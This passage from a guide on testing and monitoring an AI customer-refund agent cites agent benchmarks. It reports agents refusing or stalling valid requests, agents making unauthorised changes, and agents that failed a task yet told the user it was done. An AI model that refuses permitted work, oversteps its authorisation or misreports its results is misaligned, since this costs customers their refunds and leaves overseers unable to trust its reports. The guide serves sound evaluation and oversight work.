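The lookup also costs the shop money when it blocks a valid refund. Suppose it wrongly stops 2% of valid requests, and each one costs $15 in staff time and lost goodwill. These mistakes add about 30 cents to the 5-cent cost of each lookup, which raises the threshold for a $180 refund from 0.03% to about 0.19%. The lookup is probably still worthwhile.

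Cautious agents sometimes complete almost as many tasks as less cautious ones. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in the fewest runs (5.5%) but tied for the lowest task completion rate (85.6%). GPT-5.4 made such changes in 7.5% of runs and completed 88.1% of tasks. On SafeActBench, by contrast, one combination of model and harness took no action in 37% of the single-action cases, although each had a correct action.

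The information the software returns after blocking an action affects whether the agent can recover. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small models tried them again. The models repeated the action after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record, but after only 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and given the current value. The shop's tool should therefore return "purchased 45 days before the request; limit is 30 days" rather than "refund failed". If the agent still tries the same refund, the software should pass the conversation to an employee.

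An agent that relies on an outdated, stricter rule may wrongly refuse a refund. A check inside `issue_refund` can't prevent this, because an agent that refuses never calls that tool. The shop should add a read-only tool, such as `check_refund`, that runs the same check without paying the refund. Its software should require a result from this tool before the agent can send a refusal.

When a system of record is unavailable, the shop can still take steps it can undo. The agent can create a return label, tell the customer that the refund is waiting for confirmation, and queue the request. The shop should measure the refund window to the day the customer asked, so that a customer who writes on day 30 does not lose the refund because the policy service was down until day 31.

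## Testing the whole agent and watching it in use

The shop's refund agent now has a source map, a payment tool that reads the policy service, and a rule for passing unclear requests to staff. Each part may work alone but fail in combination with the others. For example, the tool might correctly block a payment while the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. So the shop has to test complete requests, from the customer's first message to the final state of the order, and keep measuring the agent's performance once it serves real customers.

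### Building the test cases

A test case consists of a customer's request, an order, the documents the agent can find, a date and the correct result. The test software should set the agent's clock to that date and supply saved copies of the web pages, so every run has the same conditions. A few cases should also use the live search tool, because the choice of tool affects how often a model opens pages.

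To learn whether an outdated document causes an error, a tester has to change only that document. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, did this with coding agents, which read a file of instructions at the start of each session. They took three real instructions that had become outdated, such as a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. In 732 runs, the agents worked on the same 22 tasks with the instruction left outdated, corrected or removed. The agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs but never used an outdated code location, because their tasks didn't require it. A test request must likewise depend on the refund rule, or the agent may never look for it.

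The shop could start with these seven kinds of case. Each concerns a $180 refund.

| Case | What the agent can find | Request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | Current policy | Day 45 | Refuse |
| Outdated page | Current policy, forum post | Day 45 | Refuse |
| Republished rule | Current policy, November blog post | Day 45 | Refuse |
| Old rule still applies | Current and previous policies | Day 45, bought 20 May 2026 | Pay |
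| Outdated official page | Policy page, newer notice extending the window | Day 45, goods returned | Pay |
| No current source | Forum post; policy service is down | Day 45 | Pass to staff |
| Ordinary valid request | Current policy, forum post | Day 20, goods returned | Pay |

The first two cases are a matched pair, differing only in the forum post. Because some cases end in a payment, an agent that always refuses can't score well. *TRACE* (2026) applies the same principle to agents' memories by testing whether agents keep old information that is still useful as well as whether they reject what is outdated. Each kind of case needs many variants, including requests on days 30 and 31, purchases on 31 May and 1 June, and customers who quote the old rule themselves.

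If the agent keeps notes from earlier conversations, the tester should let the agent write them itself. *Experience Rot* found that histories written by researchers can hide the problem. When such a history included one step in which the agent checked its work, most of the harm from outdated experience disappeared because the agents copied the check too. A more realistic test has the agent handle several requests under the old rule before the tester changes the rule.

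Someone who didn't write the test cases should check their expected results. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 customer-service tasks for a fictional bank with 698 documents. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked the expected final state of the database and the list of documents each task required. They also worked through at least one solution to every task by hand. The researchers kept the bank's documents consistent with each other, so anyone who borrows this method has to add outdated and conflicting pages.

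### Scoring the action as well as the answer

In ττ-bench, Shi and colleagues pass an agent on a task only if the final database and the information given to the customer are both correct. The agent's own report is no substitute for checking the database. In 347 of 348 failed runs in *Experience Rot*, agents with outdated experience told the user the task was done, even though complete documentation was available.

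A correct result can also hide reliance on an outdated source. The coding agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested fixed the bug in nearly every run, with or without the outdated instruction. In the refund case, an agent that believes the forum post will correctly pay a customer who has returned the goods by day 20, because both 30 and 60 days allow it. The tester should therefore record four things for each run:

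- whether the agent paid, refused or passed the request to staff
- what it told the customer
- which sources it read before deciding
- whether a tool blocked anything it attempted

How the agent judges a source should be scored separately from what it does. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that small models recognised useless search results but seldom stopped searching in response. Blocked attempts should also be counted separately. They cost the shop nothing, but they show that only the payment check kept the agent's mistake from causing a loss.

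The shop also needs two error rates, one for wrong payments and one for valid requests that the agent refused or delayed. Suppose it tests two agents on 100 valid and 100 invalid requests. The cautious agent wrongly pays 1 invalid request and stops 30 valid ones, while the bolder one wrongly pays 3 and stops 4. If a wrong payment costs $180 and a needless stop costs $15, the two agents' errors cost almost the same, $630 for the cautious agent and $600 for the bolder one.

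But most real requests may be valid. If 950 of every 1,000 are, the cautious agent's errors cost about $4,365 and the bolder agent's about $840. The shop should weight the test results by the mix of requests it receives.

### How agents handle misleading evidence

*When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents check doubtful evidence before they act on it. Each case in its benchmark, EnvTrustBench, has a correct action, a wrong action that misleading evidence supports, and a way for the agent to find out which is right. The agent receives an ordinary task with no hint that any evidence is misleading. Software then inspects the result and the record of the run to see whether the misleading evidence led to the wrong action.

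In one scenario, the agent has to choose the ledger for a billing job. The request, the company's register of ledgers and its policy all point to the current ledger, but according to another document, the job still uses an archived one. The agent fails if it chooses the archived ledger.

The researchers used 11 scenarios and had software generate five cases from each. They ran every case five times with each of 14 combinations of model and harness, for 3,850 runs in total. Agents took the wrong action in 3,206 runs (83.3%). The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, took the wrong action in 55.3% of its runs, and the worst, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, in 96.4%. In the ledger scenario, every combination failed at least 80% of the time.

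A good result in one scenario was a poor guide to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never took the wrong action when deciding whether a database migration could go ahead. In one case, it read a downloaded script that was supposedly authorised, noticed that running it would overwrite the decision, and consulted the current approval records instead. But in another scenario, the same combination chose the wrong ledger in every run.

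The harness made little difference on average but a large one in some scenarios. When the task was to choose a login component for a service, Qwen3.6-Plus took the wrong action in 8% of runs in the Codex harness and 96% in Claude Code. A builder therefore has to test the model in the harness the agent will use.

Sheng and colleagues point out that the 83.3% figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The cases were deliberate traps, and the software used the results of earlier cases to design later ones, which may have made them harder. *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, the EnvTrustBench paper, lists outdated information as only one of five kinds of trap and doesn't give a separate rate for it. The researchers expected agents to succeed without the misleading evidence, but they give no results for such runs. Matched pairs, in which agents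 face the same case with and without that evidence, would have shown how many of the failures it caused.

They also inspected the code of four open-source harnesses. All four could require approval before the agent ran a command, but none enforced a check on the age or origin of the evidence behind the command. A shop that uses such a harness has to build that check into its own tools.

### Finding the step that failed

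A builder can't tell from a failed test alone whether to change the search tool, the prompt or the model. Hu and colleagues' TREKTrace method finds the faulty step by rerunning the model with different documents. It requires the correct answer, the pages that support it, and a record of the original queries and results.

1. **Check the test.** A person confirms that the reference answer was right on the date in question and that the grader judged the model's answer correctly.
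2. **Look for the right evidence.** Software compares the addresses of the supporting pages with those in the search results. If they don't match, a language model checks whether other results contain the same information.
3. **Examine the queries if the evidence is missing.** If they were aimed at the right fact and period, the fault lies in retrieval. Otherwise, it lies in the queries.
4. **Rerun the model with only the right pages.** If it still gets the answer wrong, it failed to interpret the evidence.
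5. **If it succeeds, restore the noise.** The model now receives the right pages together with everything the original search returned. If it fails this time, the other pages misled it.

TREKTrace runs step 4 even if the original search missed the evidence, so one failure can have two causes. If the search found the evidence and both reruns succeed, TREKTrace labels the failure random.

TREKBench-Wild contains the same 144 questions as TREKBench-Ctrl, all taken from three existing collections, but the models have to search the web themselves. GPT-5.4 led with 70.1% correct, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.6%. Of the GPT-5.4 failures the researchers reviewed, 88.9% involved a mistake in using the evidence, and 27.8% involved the queries or the retrieval. For Gemini, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. The main problem was that conflicting pages misled the models even when the models had the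 right evidence.

These percentages appear to come from only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, so the exact shares are uncertain. The labels seem reliable, since human reviewers agreed closely with TREKTrace across 94 failures (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Search quality also mattered. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's search, 48.6% without search and 41.0% with Tavily, an outside search tool.

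In the refund case, the official policy was in the search results, so the tester would find no fault at step 2. Given only the policy, the agent would probably refuse the refund. If it paid again after the tester restored the forum and blog posts, those posts misled it. If it still refused, TREKTrace would classify the original failure as random, but according to the log, the agent never opened the policy page, which is a better explanation. The shop should therefore also check whether the agent opened the right page. It should repeat each rerun several times, since a single one can succeed or fail by chance.

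### Test answers go out of date

Step 1 of TREKTrace also revealed faults in the test questions. Hu and colleagues found that 86% of the annotation errors came from changes since the questions were written. The correct answer had changed in 76% of all annotation errors, and the page no longer supported the answer in another 10%.

The shop's test set will also become outdated. If the shop extends its refund window to 45 days, a test that still expects a refusal on day 45 will mark a correct refund as an error. A developer might then restore the old rule, thinking this fixes the agent. Each test case therefore needs an owner and an expiry date, like a policy document. Cases that run against the current policy need new answers whenever it changes, while those with a fixed date and saved pages stay correct but gradually stop resembling the shop's current business.

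### How many runs are enough

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
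| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two figures come from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, where trials are also expensive. If 100 customers a month ask for a refund after the window closes, a 1% failure rate means one wrong payment a month, and 0.1% means about one a year. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The formula requires independent runs. If the shop runs each of 60 cases five times, and the five runs of a case always give the same result, it has 60 independent results rather than 300, and the limit is about 5%. Spreading 300 runs over seven kinds of case leaves only about 43 for each, so the rate for any one kind could still be nearly 7%.

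Repeating a case can still show whether the agent is consistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent configurations on 108 tasks. Depending on the configuration, 18 to 46% of tasks did not stay within one score band over five runs. In *τ-Knowledge*, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks in a single attempt, but no agent completed more than 13.4% of tasks in all four attempts.

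To compare two versions of an agent, the shop should run both on the same cases. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, compares versions with McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one version fails and the other succeeds. Suppose there are 12 cases where only the old version fails and 3 where only the new one does. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the new version is probably better.

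Thousands of agent runs may cost more than a small shop can afford, but the code inside `issue_refund` is ordinary software. The shop can test it in seconds with every request from day 0 to day 90, for purchases on both sides of each policy change. It can then use the agent runs to test what still depends on the model, such as refusals, messages to customers and when to involve staff.

### What to log in use

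Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record for each piece of work an agent does, such as a support case. The record can include the model the company requested, the model that actually ran, the tool calls, and the policy documents involved. Each document has a digest, a short code computed from its content, so an auditor can tell whether the text has changed since. Kainan and Hershman work for the software company JFrog and don't report any use of the system in practice. They note that a signature makes changes to a record detectable but doesn't ensure that the record is complete or true.

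*EA-Graph* (2026) computes the digest from the cited passage instead of the whole file. If the shop used this method, a new phone number on the policy page would not make the refund rule look as if it had changed. For every payment and refusal, the shop should log:

- the time and the versions of the model and tools
- each source's address, type, validity period and passage digest
- when the tool retrieved each source, and whether the agent opened it or saw only a snippet
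- the result of every check, including blocked attempts
- any later reversal and the reason for it

The log should also link each fact to the tool call that supplied it, as in the evidence ledger Lin and colleagues designed for agents. The shop can then calculate a few measures every week.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Source age | Age of the oldest copy behind each action |
| Source type | Share of actions that relied on anything besides a system of record |
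| Snippet share | Share of actions whose deciding page the agent never opened |
| Old-rule delay | Time from a policy change to the last action under the old rule |
| Blocked attempts | Share of refund calls that the tool rejected |
| Reversals | Share of payments and refusals that staff later undid |

The old-rule delay should exclude purchases that the old rule still covers. It should include refusals, which the payment tool can't catch. A sudden rise in blocked attempts may mean that an outdated page has started to reach the agent, even if the shop hasn't lost any money.

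A low number of reversals may only mean that nobody noticed the errors, so the shop still needs to check random samples of decisions against the policy.

When an agent has read several pages, the log may not show which one led to its action. A tester can rerun the request without one of the pages to see whether the action changes. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) uses traces with enough information to restart an agent partway through a task. It then inserts a fault, such as an outdated document, to see whether the agent recovers.

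### A drill after every policy change

An agent is most likely to apply an old rule just after the shop has changed it, so the shop should run a drill whenever it changes a policy. For example, the shop might extend its refund window from 30 to 45 days for purchases made on or after 1 March 2027.

1. **Before the change,** the policy's owner enters the new version in the policy service and gives the old version an end date. The owner also updates the expected results in the test set.
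2. **The tester adds a pair of cases on either side of the change.** A customer who bought something on 28 February and asks for a refund on day 40 should get a refusal. One who bought it on 1 March and asks on day 40 should get the money, provided the shop has received the goods.
3. **On the day of the change,** the tester runs the whole set in a copy of the system that can't pay out real money. Some runs should include the old policy page among the search results on purpose.
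4. **The tester repeats the live-search cases** after an hour, a day and three days, since search tools may keep old copies that long. Any page that still gives 30 days without an end date goes on a list for correction.
5. **Staff search the log** for real decisions made under the old rule after the change. Because the new window is longer, they should look for wrongful refusals in particular, and contact those customers.
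6. **If they find any such decision,** employees approve all refunds and refusals themselves until someone has fixed the cause and the tests pass again.

Staff won't know the old-rule delay straight away in this example. The two rules first give different results on day 31, so no customer can be wrongly refused before 1 April. Staff should therefore search the log again in mid-April, when purchases from the first days of March reach day 45.
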